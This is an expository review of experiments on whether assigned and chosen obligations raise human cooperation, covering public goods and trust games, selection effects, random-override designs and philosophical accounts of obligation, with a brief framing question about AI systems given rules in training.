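# Assigned and chosen obligations: what experiments on human cooperation show, and whether they can guide expectations about AI

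## The claim, and the games in which it is tested

Economists and psychologists study cooperation by placing people in social dilemmas, where each person gains by not cooperating but all are better off if all cooperate. Fishing crews who share a stock of fish face such a dilemma, as do flatmates who share a kitchen. A common remedy is an obligation, meaning a requirement to act in a certain way that a person is told of or accepts, whether or not a penalty backs it. Experiments show that an obligation can influence people who look after their own interests, even though it need not change anyone's earnings. Researchers disagree about whether people must choose an obligation for it to work fully, or at all.

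The claim is that a shared obligation raises cooperation whether it is assigned or chosen. An obligation is shared when every member of a group has it and knows that the others do too. It is assigned when someone else places it on a person who cannot decline, and chosen when the person takes it on but could have declined.

The question comes up for AI systems because developers assign them obligations through training and written instructions, with no option to decline. If obligations raised cooperation among people only when people chose them, the human experiments would offer little reason to expect assigned rules to make AI systems more cooperative.

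### Three versions of the claim

Someone who says that assigned obligations "work" may mean any of several things, and the evidence needed differs for each.

The weak version of the claim is that assigned obligations have some effect. A researcher can test this by comparing people under an assigned obligation with people under none, or under a less demanding one. Galbiati and Vertova (2007) did this in *Behavioural Effects of Obligations*. They varied the minimum contribution required to a common pot, held the penalties and rewards constant, and found a clear effect on what people gave.

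The strong version of the claim is that assigned obligations have the same effect as chosen ones. Testing it requires both kinds of obligation in the same setting, and the results of such tests conflict. Davis and Jaber-Lopez (2023), in *Do voluntary commitment mechanisms improve welfare?*, let participants produce wealth, protect it or take it from each other. Those who chose to sign an oath behaved much like those who had to sign one. Kingsuwankul (2025), in *Are mandatory oaths effective in groups?*, studied lying in groups and found the oath more effective when people took it voluntarily.

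The irrelevance version goes further and holds that choice plays no part in how obligations work. Equal averages can't establish this, because it is a claim about causes. For example, an assigned obligation might lead each of four people to contribute 4 extra tokens, 16 in all. When the same obligation is optional, two of the four might accept it and contribute 8 extra tokens each, again 16 in all. The averages match, so the strong version looks true, but each person who accepted gave twice as many extra tokens as each person assigned the obligation. That difference could come from the act of choosing, from more cooperative people being the ones who accept, or from what they learn about each other from their acceptance. The strong version would also be true if neither kind of obligation had any effect.

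### Obligations, promises and oaths

In everyday use, the word "obligation" covers a wide range of cases. *H. L. A. Hart on Legal and Moral Obligation*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, lists among its examples a legal obligation to report embezzled money as income and a social obligation to thank one's weekend hosts in writing. A jury summons is an assigned obligation, while a club member who offers to serve as treasurer takes on an elected one. Both kinds can be shared. Drivers on the same road share an assigned obligation to keep to the speed limit, and neighbours who all agree to clear snow from the pavement share an elected one.

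A commitment is narrower, in that it binds a person to a future action through their own word or a joint undertaking. *The Sense of Commitment* (Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich, 2016) sets out the standard philosophical conception, in which one person gives an assurance, the other acknowledges it, and both know this has happened. In the paper's example, Susie tells Jennifer she will pick up the children from school, and Jennifer acknowledges it. Two people can also jointly commit to a shared goal, such as digging a hole.

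Promising is the most familiar way to make a commitment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Promises* (2008), promissory obligations are voluntary, since nobody has to make promises but people must keep the ones they make. A promise is therefore the standard case of an elected obligation. The entry also notes that people owe the duty not to harm to everyone, but owe what they have promised only to those they promised it to.

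An oath is a formal declaration, usually in set words, in which a person commits to following a norm. Some oaths are compulsory. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Dutch Bankers Oath, introduced in 2015, which requires everyone in the country's financial sector to put the interests of clients and society above their own. Bankers speak in the first person, as people do when they promise, but they can't refuse and keep their jobs. Oaths are useful for testing the strong version of the claim because researchers can require some people to take an oath and offer others the same one.

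"Elected" is a safer word here than "voluntary", because some philosophers call an obligation voluntary whenever someone's will creates it, even someone else's. The philosopher David Owens notes that on this usage an order imposes a voluntary obligation on the person who receives it, although that person did not choose it. "Voluntary" is also ambiguous in laboratory experiments, because participants have agreed to take part, so even an obligation that the experimenter assigns is part of something they chose to do. In the experiments, "assigned" means only that participants could not refuse that particular requirement and continue.

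### Having an obligation, feeling it, and acting on it

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished being obliged to do something from having an obligation to do it. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), a gunman orders a man to hand over his money. Hart argues that the man was obliged to hand it over but had no obligation to do so. A swindler who makes off without paying the rent had an obligation to pay, even though he felt no pressure to. For Hart, whether someone has an obligation depends on whether a rule covers the case and whether the group seriously presses people to follow it, and the person's own fears and feelings don't settle the question.

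A person has a moral or legal obligation when rules or promises require something of them, whether or not they are likely to be punished in the particular case. A man who has bribed the court still has an obligation to report for military service. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* adds that an obligation not to murder cannot merely mean that murderers will be punished, since under the law murdering and going to jail is not as acceptable as not murdering.

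People can feel obliged where no obligation exists. Michael and colleagues describe Carla running for a lift while Victor stands inside next to the button. Victor has promised nothing, yet he may feel that he must hold the door because he believes Carla expects it. The feeling also comes in degrees, whereas a promise has either been made or not. *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* applies the same account to robots and points out that people may feel or act committed even when they wouldn't judge that any commitment exists.

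Experiments mostly measure whether people act as if obliged. Take a participant whose instructions require a contribution of 16 tokens out of 20, and who contributes 16. She may think the requirement binds her, she may expect the others to follow it and want to do her part, or she may just want to please the experimenter. Her recorded contribution is the same in each case. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of research on people and AI, similarly treats responding to a partner's actions and feeling an obligation to reciprocate as separable parts of cooperation. Asking participants what they expect of others can rule out some explanations, but a contribution still doesn't show what the participant felt.

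A line in a set of instructions may not create an obligation in Hart's sense, because anonymous strangers in a laboratory exert little of the social pressure he had in mind. Galbiati and Vertova attached a small chance of a penalty or reward to their required minimum because they regarded a requirement without consequences as only a suggestion. When an assigned obligation fails to change behaviour, it may be because participants never took it as binding.

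### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both defect for this reason, each earns 1, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. In repeated versions, the same pair may play many rounds, so each can respond to the other's earlier choices.

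The payoffs also show why a promise differs from an enforced commitment, which the player cannot break. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that an unconditional commitment does not overcome the dilemma but a conditional one does. If Ann must cooperate whatever Bob does, Bob still earns 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If Ann must match Bob's choice, he earns 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperation is in his interest. A person who makes an ordinary promise or oath can break it and keep the money, so if it raises cooperation, it does so by some means other than a guarantee.

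In the trust game, a sender starts with, say, 10 euros and may pass any part of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the sender passes all 10 and the receiver returns half of the resulting 30, each ends with 15. If the receiver keeps everything, the sender ends with nothing. A sender who expects that will pass nothing, and neither player gains from the tripling. The receiver knows what the sender has done before she decides, so her choice does not depend on guessing what the sender will do. This makes the game a fairly clean test of whether people keep a promise when doing so costs them money.

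Most of the experiments on rules use the public goods game, in which players divide money between themselves and a common pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Take four players with 20 tokens each, and let the experimenter multiply the pot by 1.6. Every token contributed then pays 0.4 to each of the four players, including the one who gave it. A player's earnings are

$$20 - \text{own contribution} + 0.4 \times \text{total contributions}.$$

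If all four contribute everything, the pot receives 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth, a free-rider, contributes nothing, the free-rider earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and each contributor earns 24.

| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
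| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

Each token a player contributes costs him 1 and returns 0.4, so he earns 12 less by contributing all 20 than by contributing nothing, whatever the others contribute. The group as a whole gains a net 0.6 from each token. The dilemma persists as long as each player's return per token is below 1 but above 1 divided by the number of players, which is 0.25 with four players. *The determinants of trust*, a study of large representative samples in six OECD countries, used this game with the same group size and multiplier, but each player held 10 units instead of 20.

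### Conditional cooperation and the decline of contributions

A purely selfish player contributes nothing in this game. *Nudge for (the Public) Good* reports that real participants usually begin by contributing 40 to 60 per cent of what they hold. Much of this comes from conditional cooperation, in which people cooperate to the extent that they expect others to.

Fischbacher, Gaechter and Fehr, in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, measured conditional cooperation directly. They asked each participant to fill in a schedule of how much he or she would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. To make the answers count, they randomly picked one member of each group, whose schedule determined that member's actual contribution. About half the participants gave more when the others gave more, and about a third gave nothing regardless of what the others gave.

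An obligation that everyone hears about can raise contributions just by changing what people expect of one another. A conditional cooperator who learns that everyone in the group must contribute 16 tokens may expect others to give more, and so give more herself, without feeling bound by the requirement. To show that the obligation itself influenced her, experimenters have to hold her expectations of others fixed.

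Conditional cooperation is also fragile, and contributions typically fall when the game runs for many rounds. *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers* reports data from 27 successive public goods games, in which the average contribution fell from 6.53 tokens in the first period to 1.64 in the ninth and 1.07 in the last. About 59 per cent of participants contributed something at the start and 21 per cent at the end. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) set out to explain why contributions decline, and they cite prisoner's dilemma experiments in which cooperation declined too.

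One explanation for falling contributions is disappointment: conditional cooperators find that others give less than they had hoped, and cut back in response. Very little selfishness is enough to start this decline. If every player gave 80 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round, a group that started at 10 tokens each would be down to about 3 after five more rounds. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* favours a rival explanation, that players gradually learn what serves their own interest. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, found that a significant fraction of conditional cooperators became unconditional defectors during a repeated game, while the opposite change was rare. This is evidence that disappointment is not the full explanation, since these players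 were no longer willing to match cooperation at all.

If disappointment causes the decline in contributions, an obligation could stop it by keeping expectations high, even if nobody feels bound. If learning causes it, the obligation has to give people a reason to contribute even after they understand that free-riding pays.

Because of this decline, a group under an obligation that keeps contributing half its tokens for twenty rounds has done well, even if it never rises above an ordinary starting level. A single-round experiment can't detect that benefit. The decline is a tendency with exceptions. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* reports a 40-round game in which contributions in groups without any sanctions fell, recovered about halfway through, and then fell again. Researchers who test an obligation over repeated rounds therefore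 need a comparison group that plays the same game without it.

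## How to separate the effect of an obligation from the effect of choosing it

The strong claim that assigned obligations work as well as chosen ones is hard to test fairly, because an experimenter can choose at random who has to take an oath but not who agrees to take one.

Suppose an experimenter requires everyone in one room to pledge a contribution and lets people in a second room choose whether to make the same pledge. She finds that those who chose to pledge are more cooperative than the people in the first room. If uncooperative people tend to decline, this difference would appear even if the pledge affected nobody, because the comparison excludes the decliners in the second room but includes people like them in the first. The difference therefore doesn't show that choosing the pledge made it stronger. The same selection effect could explain the observation by Ismayilov and Potters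 (2017) that promises elicited by a third party do less for cooperation than promises people volunteer.

Self-selection can make voting appear to have an effect when it has none. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, simulated 100 groups of five players. Half the groups voted on which of two environments to play in, and a random draw decided for the other half. The simulated players' behaviour depended only on their type, so voting had no effect on it. Yet comparing voting groups with random-draw groups in the same environment still showed a statistically significant effect about 85 per cent of the time, because players who favoured an environment were overrepresented in the groups that voted for it.

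### Three parts of the gap

The selection effect is the difference in behavior that arises because those who accept an obligation were already more cooperative than those who decline it. For example, skippers who sign up to a voluntary catch limit may be the ones who already fished less.

The signalling effect is a change in people's behaviour that occurs because they see others accept an obligation and infer what those others are likely to do. A skipper who sees that every other crew has signed a catch limit may expect them to fish less, and if he is a conditional cooperator he will fish less too. He learns less from a compulsory limit, because it applies to the other crews whatever they intend.

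The choice effect is what remains of the advantage of an elected obligation once selection and signalling are removed. To write the three as a sum, let $C$ be the average cooperation of acceptors under the obligation they chose, and $A$ the average cooperation of everyone in a group assigned it. Two further averages describe how the acceptors would have behaved under an assigned obligation: $U$ if they knew nothing about who else was willing to accept it, and $I$ if they knew as much as they learned when they chose. Then

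$$C - A = \underbrace{(U - A)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{(I - U)}_{\text{signalling}} + \underbrace{(C - I)}_{\text{choice}}.$$

The experimenter with two rooms observes only $C$ and $A$. She can't work out $U$ or $I$ without knowing which people in the assigned room would have accepted.

In *Democracy and resilient pro-social behavioral change*, Kamei (2016) divides the effect of voting on a rule in much the same way and calls the remainder the democracy premium. This division doesn't explain the remainder, which might come from pride in keeping one's word or from dislike of taking orders. The remainder also includes any error in estimating selection or signalling.

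### An invented example

Suppose that, of 100 people, 60 would accept an obligation if the experimenter offered it and 40 would refuse. Without an obligation, the willing people cooperate 60 per cent of the time and the unwilling 20 per cent. Being under an obligation raises anyone's cooperation by 10 percentage points, whether or not they chose it.

| | 60 willing types | 40 unwilling types | All 100 |
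|---|---|---|---|
| No obligation | 60% | 20% | 44% |
| Obligation assigned to all | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| Obligation offered | 70% (all accept) | 20% (all decline) | 50% |

People who accept the obligation cooperate at 70 per cent, and people who are assigned it cooperate at 54 per cent. Selection explains the whole 16-point gap, because people who would have accepted the obligation also cooperate at 70 per cent when it is assigned to them. Comparing acceptors with decliners is even more misleading, because the obligation accounts for only 10 of the 50 points between them.

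Assigning the obligation does more for the group than offering it, 54 per cent against 50, because assignment also affects unwilling people. A policymaker who looked only at the acceptors' 70 per cent would choose to offer the obligation, which is the less effective policy. This ranking depends on unwilling people responding to an assigned obligation. If they ignored it and stayed at 20 per cent, both policies would give 50 per cent.

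The example also shows that the strong version of the claim is ambiguous. Both kinds of obligation add 10 points for each person under them, so by that measure their effects are the same. Averaged over the whole group, assigning the obligation adds 10 points and offering it adds 6.

Signalling and choice would widen the acceptors' lead. If learning that others had accepted raised their rate to 75 per cent, and the act of choosing raised it further to 78, they would lead the assigned group by 24 points: 16 from selection, 5 from signalling and 3 from choice.

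### Comparing whole groups

The simplest remedy is to keep people who decline the obligation in the analysis. The experimenter places people in conditions at random and compares everyone who was offered the obligation with everyone who was assigned it. Both groups then have the same mix of people on average, so selection can't create a difference between them. In the invented example, she would compare 50 per cent with 54 and would not conclude that choosing helps.

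Ismayilov and Potters changed their conclusion about promises after making a comparison of this kind. In *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* (2015), they ran a trust game in which receivers could write messages to senders. Receivers who made a promise were more likely to be trustworthy, even when the experimenters never delivered the message. In an earlier version, *Promises as commitments*, the researchers took this to suggest that a promise commits the person who makes it, regardless of its effect on the recipient. They then added a treatment in which receivers could send messages but not promises, and average cooperation did not fall. They concluded that cooperators are simply more likely to make promises. That is the natural reading, although the average would also stay level if promising made some people more trustworthy and being able to withhold a promise made others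 less so.

Comparing everyone who was offered an obligation with everyone who was assigned it can show whether it is better to offer the obligation or assign it. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing, because the result for the offered group depends on how many people accept as well as on how the obligation affects them.

*What Can We Learn From A Doubly Randomized Preference Trial?* shows that, with extra assumptions, three randomly formed groups (one treated, one untreated and one left to choose) are enough to estimate separate effects for people in general, for those who would choose the treatment and for those who would decline it. In the invented example, offering the obligation raises the group average by 6 points. Because 60 per cent accept, that is an average of 10 points per acceptor. Assigning the obligation to everyone raises the group average by another 4 points,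 which is also an average of 10 points for each of the 40 per cent who would have declined.

But this arithmetic assumes that an obligation affects a willing person equally whether she chose it or not, which is the point in dispute. Suppose instead that an assigned obligation did nothing for willing types and raised unwilling types from 20 to 45 per cent, while a chosen obligation raised willing types from 60 to 70 per cent. Choice would then have an effect of 10 points among willing types, but the three group averages would still be 44, 54 and 50, so no analysis of those averages could distinguish the two cases.

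Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, explicitly assume in their notation that a treatment works the same way whether people choose it or a researcher imposes it. In medicine, the term "preference effect" can also mislead. Walter, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials*, define it by comparing how much better treatment A works than treatment B among patients who would choose A and among those who would choose B. By this definition, there might be a preference effect because patients who want surgery do their exercises afterwards and so benefit more from it, even if the act of choosing adds nothing.

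### Random override

To measure the effect of choosing, the experimenter has to know which of the people given an obligation would have accepted it. Random override provides this information by having everyone state a choice and then letting chance decide whether the choice counts. Some of the people who said yes then have the obligation because they accepted it, and others because the computer imposed it. Chance separated these two groups, so selection can't explain a difference in how they behave. In the two cases with identical averages, people who said yes but had the obligation imposed would cooperate at 70 per cent if choosing made no difference and at 60 per cent if it did.

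Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, applied this logic to groups of four who voted on whether to fine players who defect on a cooperating partner. A computer either followed the majority or ignored the votes and decided at random. The researchers could then compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs, but differed in whether the vote or the computer had decided. But voting is not quite the same as individual acceptance, because someone who votes against a rule and loses is under an assigned obligation, even though the group chose it.

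The comparison also requires that each person's vote be unrelated to the votes of the rest of the group. Otherwise supporters in groups that chose the fine might differ from supporters in groups that had it imposed. Participants had already played ten rounds together, which could have made their votes related, but the researchers found no sign of this.

Override gives people a reason to answer honestly, because their answer may count. Survey questions lack this advantage, and Knox and colleagues warn that people often misreport what they would choose. For this reason, *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) proposes trials designed to make honest answers worthwhile. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) also asks for preferences before randomization, but it has to assume that people act on what they stated. Participants who believed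 an override was almost certain would have little reason to be honest, and might accept an obligation just to look good.

Even with random override, the vote can still act as a signal. If the computer follows the votes and the group adopts the fine, each member learns that at least half the group wanted it, whereas members learn nothing about each other's votes if the computer imposes the fine. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman therefore ran extra sessions in which they told participants whether at least two or at most two of the four had voted for the fine, so that people under an imposed fine could know as much about their group's votes as people under a chosen one.

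A harder problem, which Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei point out, is that having a vote overridden may affect behaviour differently from never having voted. *Effects of participant preferences in unblinded randomized controlled trials* found that people who received the option they did not want felt less positive about taking part, although having a choice had no effect overall. Someone who accepted the obligation and then has it imposed anyway has less to resent, but she may still feel ignored and cooperate less, which would make the comparison overstate the effect of choosing. Or she may feel bound because she has already said yes. The imposed obligation would then be partly chosen, and the comparison would understate the effect.

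For votes, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei avoid this problem by not asking people in the imposed condition for their preference. The researcher measures how supporters and opponents behaved in the groups that voted the rule in, then averages the two using their shares of the whole population. This corrects for the overrepresentation of supporters in those groups. In simulations with no real effect, the method wrongly detected an effect in fewer than 6 per cent of runs, but this rose to about 15 per cent when members of the same group resembled each other. The method doesn't remove the effect of signalling. It also needs opponents who ended up under the rule, so it can't be used when individuals are offered an obligation, because those who decline don't have it.

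### Partial remedies

Experimenters can also measure how cooperative people are before introducing any obligation. Participants might first play a few ordinary rounds. The experimenter would then compare those who accepted the obligation with those who were assigned it and had contributed just as much in those rounds. *On measuring and reducing selection bias with a quasi-doubly randomized preference trial* (2017) recommends taking such measurements before people choose or receive an assignment, when the treatment can't yet have affected the results.

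The weakness is that earlier contributions would not distinguish between two people who cooperate equally without a promise, even if only one would feel bound by a promise. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman recorded participants' earlier cooperation, test scores, politics and several other characteristics, as well as their partners' cooperation, which together accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in votes. Much of the rest may be chance, but some could be differences in how people respond to rules.

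Experimenters can also hide participants' choices from one another. If people don't learn who accepted the obligation before deciding whether to cooperate, they can't respond to others' acceptance. Selection remains, as the undelivered promises in the trust game showed. Acceptors may also guess that most people are like them, and so expect more cooperation without any signal from others.

Hiding choices also means that members don't know who else has the obligation, so it is no longer shared. An experimenter who compares privately accepted pledges with a publicly announced rule therefore changes both whether members chose the obligation and whether they know who else has it. It is better to give both groups the same information about who has the obligation.

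The remaining remedy is to make the offer so attractive that nearly everyone accepts. Woike and Kanngiesser (2019), in *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, let people take 5 cents outright, or 15 cents if they promised to give 5 back, so even someone who meant to break the promise had reason to make it. Between 84 and 88 per cent made the promise. High acceptance limits how much selection can bias the result. In another invented example, 90 of 100 people accept and 72 of them keep their word. If all 100 had promised, between 72 and 82 would have kept their word, depending on how the ten who declined would have behaved.

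Some of those who still declined in the experiment said they wanted to avoid a commitment. Such people may take promises more seriously than most, so selection could even make acceptors look less reliable than the whole group. A generous offer also changes the choice itself, since people who accept for the money may not feel much obligation. Woike and Kanngiesser deliberately left out an assigned condition, partly because they regard promising as voluntary by definition, so there is nothing to compare the promises with.

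### A minimum design

None of these remedies is enough on its own, but an experiment can combine them. To test the strong version of the claim, the experiment needs at least five conditions, with participants placed in them at random.

| Condition | Do participants state a choice? | Who has the obligation? |
|---|---|---|
| No obligation | No | Nobody |
| Assigned | No | Everyone |
| Elected | Yes, and it counts | Those who accept |
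| Override: imposed | Yes, but it does not count | Everyone |
| Override: withheld | Yes, but it does not count | Nobody |

The difference between the assigned condition and the condition with no obligation tests the weak version. Comparing everyone in the elected condition with everyone in the assigned condition shows whether offering the obligation helps a group as much as assigning it.

The key comparison for the effect on individuals is between acceptors whose choice counted and acceptors who had the obligation imposed. If both groups know the same about the other members, a difference between them is the effect of choosing, apart from any reaction to the override. The experimenter can check for such a reaction by comparing the assigned condition, where nobody stated a choice, with everyone in the imposed override, acceptors and decliners together. This check is imperfect because resentment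 among decliners could cancel out a sense of commitment among acceptors.

The experimenter has to override choices in both directions, sometimes imposing the obligation and sometimes withholding it. Acceptors might behave alike in the elected and imposed conditions because the obligation has no effect, and the withheld condition shows how they behave without it. In the original invented example, acceptors would cooperate at 70 per cent with the obligation imposed and 60 per cent with it withheld, and decliners at 30 and 20 per cent. The experimenter would see that the obligation adds 10 points for both types, and that acceptors cooperate more than decliners even without it.

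Group play complicates the comparison because an acceptor in the elected condition may share a group with people who declined, whereas an imposed obligation binds everyone. One solution is to compare only groups in which every member accepted, and to tell members in both conditions that everyone in their group did so. But if 60 per cent of people accept, only about 13 in 100 groups of four will consist entirely of acceptors. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman had a similar problem when they restricted one analysis to groups with tied votes, which left them with 23 of their 69 groups and an inconclusive result. Letting groups vote avoids the problem of mixed groups, since the outcome binds every member, but the experiment then tests collective choice rather than individual acceptance.

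To study how group members influence each other, researchers can randomize in two stages, first choosing how many people in each group will have the obligation and then which ones. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) shows that such designs can detect effects passing from one member to another, though usually with less precision than randomizing individuals directly.

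The cleanest measure of the effect of choosing an obligation is the first decision people make after it takes effect. After the first round, people respond to what their partners did, and those in groups that chose a rule are more likely to have partners who wanted it. Selection among the partners therefore affects a person's later decisions even when the experimenter has accounted for that person's own choice.

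## What makes an obligation shared, and whether sharing matters

People can have the same obligation without being connected by it. For example, a landlord might want his three tenants to keep the front steps clear of snow. If he writes to each of them privately and none knows about the other letters, their obligations are parallel. If he posts the demand in the hall, where all three read it and know that the others have read it too, the obligation is common, which is what "shared" has meant so far. If the tenants agree among themselves to keep the steps clear, they have a joint commitment, and they owe it to each other to do the work.

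A tenant who skips a week after getting a private letter has failed only the landlord. Under the notice in the hall, her neighbours may resent doing their part while she does not, but the landlord can still excuse her without asking them. Under the agreement, her neighbours can demand that she do her share, and she needs their consent to be excused.

A parallel obligation can influence a person only through her own view of it and any penalty for breaking it. A common one can also change what she expects others to do, and a joint commitment gives her a duty to them. People can depend on each other for money without sharing an obligation. If their pay depends on giving matching reports, they need each other's cooperation even if each took an oath in private.

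### Gilbert's account of joint commitment

In *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation* (1993), the philosopher Margaret Gilbert starts from an everyday agreement. Mike suggests that he walk Fido at three and that Jane feed the dog at five, and Jane says that's fine. Philosophers usually treat this as an exchange of promises. Gilbert objects that Mike would then be bound before Jane replied, and that Jane's promise would still bind her after Mike had broken his. She argues that in a real agreement both obligations begin at the same moment and neither can exist without the other.

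Gilbert therefore treats an agreement as a joint decision. Each person openly expresses readiness to accept the plan together with the other, and both know that this has happened. She compares the result to a string that two people hold taut between them, which neither can do alone. Neither person can withdraw from the commitment alone, but if one breaks it, the other is no longer bound.

This is also why she thinks a joint commitment creates an obligation and a personal decision does not. Someone who decides to eat lunch in the factory cafeteria has a reason to go there but can drop that reason by changing their mind, whereas Jane can't drop hers unless Mike agrees.

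Many philosophers hold that agreements made under coercion don't bind, and some hold that they aren't agreements at all. One of their arguments is that agreements must be voluntary and coerced ones are not. Gilbert replies that "voluntary" can mean either that a person decided to do something or that the decision was free of pressure, and that an agreement must be voluntary only in the first sense. If a trickster covers up a contract so that Betty thinks she is signing an autograph, she hasn't decided to agree to anything. If he holds a gun to her head, she may well decide to sign, and mean it, because her other options are worse.

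Another argument is that a coerced agreement is not genuine, because every genuine agreement creates a moral obligation and a coerced one does not. Gilbert answers that people would then have to judge how much pressure is morally too much before they could know whether they had agreed, yet knowing that one has agreed seems simple. She also separates the obligation of an agreement from what a person should do, all things considered. Someone who misses a party to save a life has acted rightly but has still broken her agreement to attend. Similarly, Ben, who agrees to marry Emily while her father points a shotgun at him, has an obligation that he may be right not to fulfil.

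The most serious difficulty for this account is that it seems to let Emily's father gain power over Ben by threatening to shoot him. If a joint commitment binds Ben to the father, Ben needs the father's consent to get out of it, and most people would deny that the father has gained any such power. Gilbert can reply that Ben may still owe him nothing morally. But her opponents mainly wanted to deny the moral obligation, so with this reply the two sides are closer than they first appear.

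Gilbert also suggests that people might force an agreement because those who have agreed know they have an obligation, and this may move them to act. Experiments can test whether it does. Someone who must take an oath before others at least tells them that she accepts it, so on Gilbert's account a compulsory oath could create a joint commitment. A line of instructions that requires 16 tokens but no reply could not do so on its own. Her argument therefore lends support to only some assigned obligations.

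### Consent and fair play

The opposing view is that an agreement binds a person to others only if she entered it voluntarily, and not under coercion. The philosopher A. J. Simmons, Gilbert's main opponent on this point, extends this to people who accept heavy duties of citizenship because their only alternative is to emigrate. He argues that their agreement does not bind them either, even though they may not be coerced in the strict sense. An advantage of this view is that it explains why someone who agrees under threat to be a servant has no obligation to serve.

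Consent is hard to defend as a general account of obligation, because some obligations arise without it. Gilbert gives the example of Sally, who is out walking when a child trips in front of her and breaks an arm. Nobody else is near, and Sally ought to help although she has promised nothing. Defenders of consent can accept this and limit their claim to the rules of groups. But they must then explain why someone who benefits from a rule that everyone else keeps would owe the others nothing just because she never agreed to it.

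H. L. A. Hart's 1955 principle of fair play offers an answer to what makes an obligation shared. When people limit their own freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, those who have benefited owe them the same restraint in return, even if they never promised it. If three players in the public goods game follow a rule and contribute 20 tokens each, the fourth player receives 24 tokens from the common pot. By Hart's principle, she would owe her own contribution to the other three rather than to the experimenter. The obligation depends on the others having done their part, so no one has a duty under this principle to keep contributing when nobody else does.

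The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to the principle of fair play with an example. Suppose your neighbourhood sets up a public address system, and each resident takes a day to run it, telling stories and playing records. You have enjoyed listening from your window. Nozick thought you would not have to give up a day when your turn came, since a group cannot obligate people by giving them benefits they never asked for. Defenders of fair play can limit the principle to benefits that people willingly accept, but accepting a benefit while knowing what you will have to do in return begins to look like consent. Players in a public goods game also cannot refuse their share of the pot.

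Real cases seldom separate these accounts, because people who cooperate under rules have usually also shown each other that they are willing to cooperate. Gilbert (1999) makes a related point in *Obligation and Joint Commitment*, arguing that some of the central situations in which Hart finds obligations also involve joint commitments. Experiments can study cooperation without an agreement. They can show whether people act or judge as if working together had created an obligation, though they can't settle what people owe.

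### Acting together without a promise

In *Effort and performance in a cooperative activity*, Chennells and Michael (2018) had people play a game with a partner who, unknown to them, was a computer program. In each round, the partner first appeared to complete an easy or a difficult task, which unlocked the participant's part of the game. The participant then pressed a key to move a cursor and collect coins, and the two shared the earnings equally. Moving the cursor became harder as the round went on, and participants could end the round at any time.

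The 27 people analysed continued for a median of about 144 seconds when their partner seemed to have worked hard, and 126 seconds when their partner seemed to have made little effort. The median number of key presses was also higher when the partner seemed to have worked hard, at 848 compared with 759. Participants had not promised anything, but they were also earning money for themselves. A difficult task may have made the round seem more worth finishing, regardless of who had done the work.

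McEllin, Felber and Michael (2022), in *The fruits of our labour*, used a measure that did not involve participants' own earnings. They asked 56 people to drum in time with two partners, one who adapted to the participant's rhythm and one who did not. A research assistant played both partners, and could not hear the participant when playing the unadaptive one. Half the participants believed both partners could hear them, so the unadaptive partner seemed unwilling to adjust. The other half believed neither partner could hear them, so the unadaptive partner seemed unable to adjust. Afterwards, participants could earn points for each partner by pressing a space bar for as long as they liked.

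In a second experiment, 52 people tried to choose the same striped patterns as two computer-controlled partners. The adaptive partner usually picked patterns that the participant could easily tell apart from the rest. The participants' beliefs in this experiment were about whether the partners could see their screen.

| Average key presses | For the adaptive partner | For the unadaptive partner |
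|---|---|---|
| Drumming, partners seemed able to adapt | 256 | 203 |
| Drumming, partners seemed unable to adapt | 235 | 217 |
| Matching patterns, partners seemed able to adapt | 272 | 206 |
| Matching patterns, partners seemed unable to adapt | 262 | 254 |

In both experiments, the adaptive partner's lead was larger when the other partner seemed unwilling to adapt than when they seemed unable to. In the drumming experiment, a smaller lead remained even when participants believed that neither partner could hear them, so drumming in time seems to matter somewhat on its own. Worse coordination did not explain the larger lead, because participants were equally out of time with the unadaptive drummer whether they believed that drummer was unwilling or unable to adapt.

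The researchers call this persistence commitment, but reciprocity or annoyance could also produce it. In the pattern experiment, people who thought the partners could adapt made only 10 more presses for the adaptive partner than people who thought the partners could not, but 48 fewer for the unadaptive one. Most of the effect could therefore come from people withdrawing effort from a partner who seemed inconsiderate, though this is hard to tell without a neutral partner for comparison. McEllin and colleagues tried to measure participants' feelings towards their partners after the drumming, but many participants left the questionnaires incomplete or gave every item the same answer.

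Both studies measured behaviour in pairs in a laboratory, a typical setup for this research. *Turning on the we-mode* (Sarabi, Gillebaart and de Ridder, 2025) reviewed 34 experimental papers on people who coordinate their actions. All the experiments took place in laboratories, most used pairs, and none used groups larger than four.

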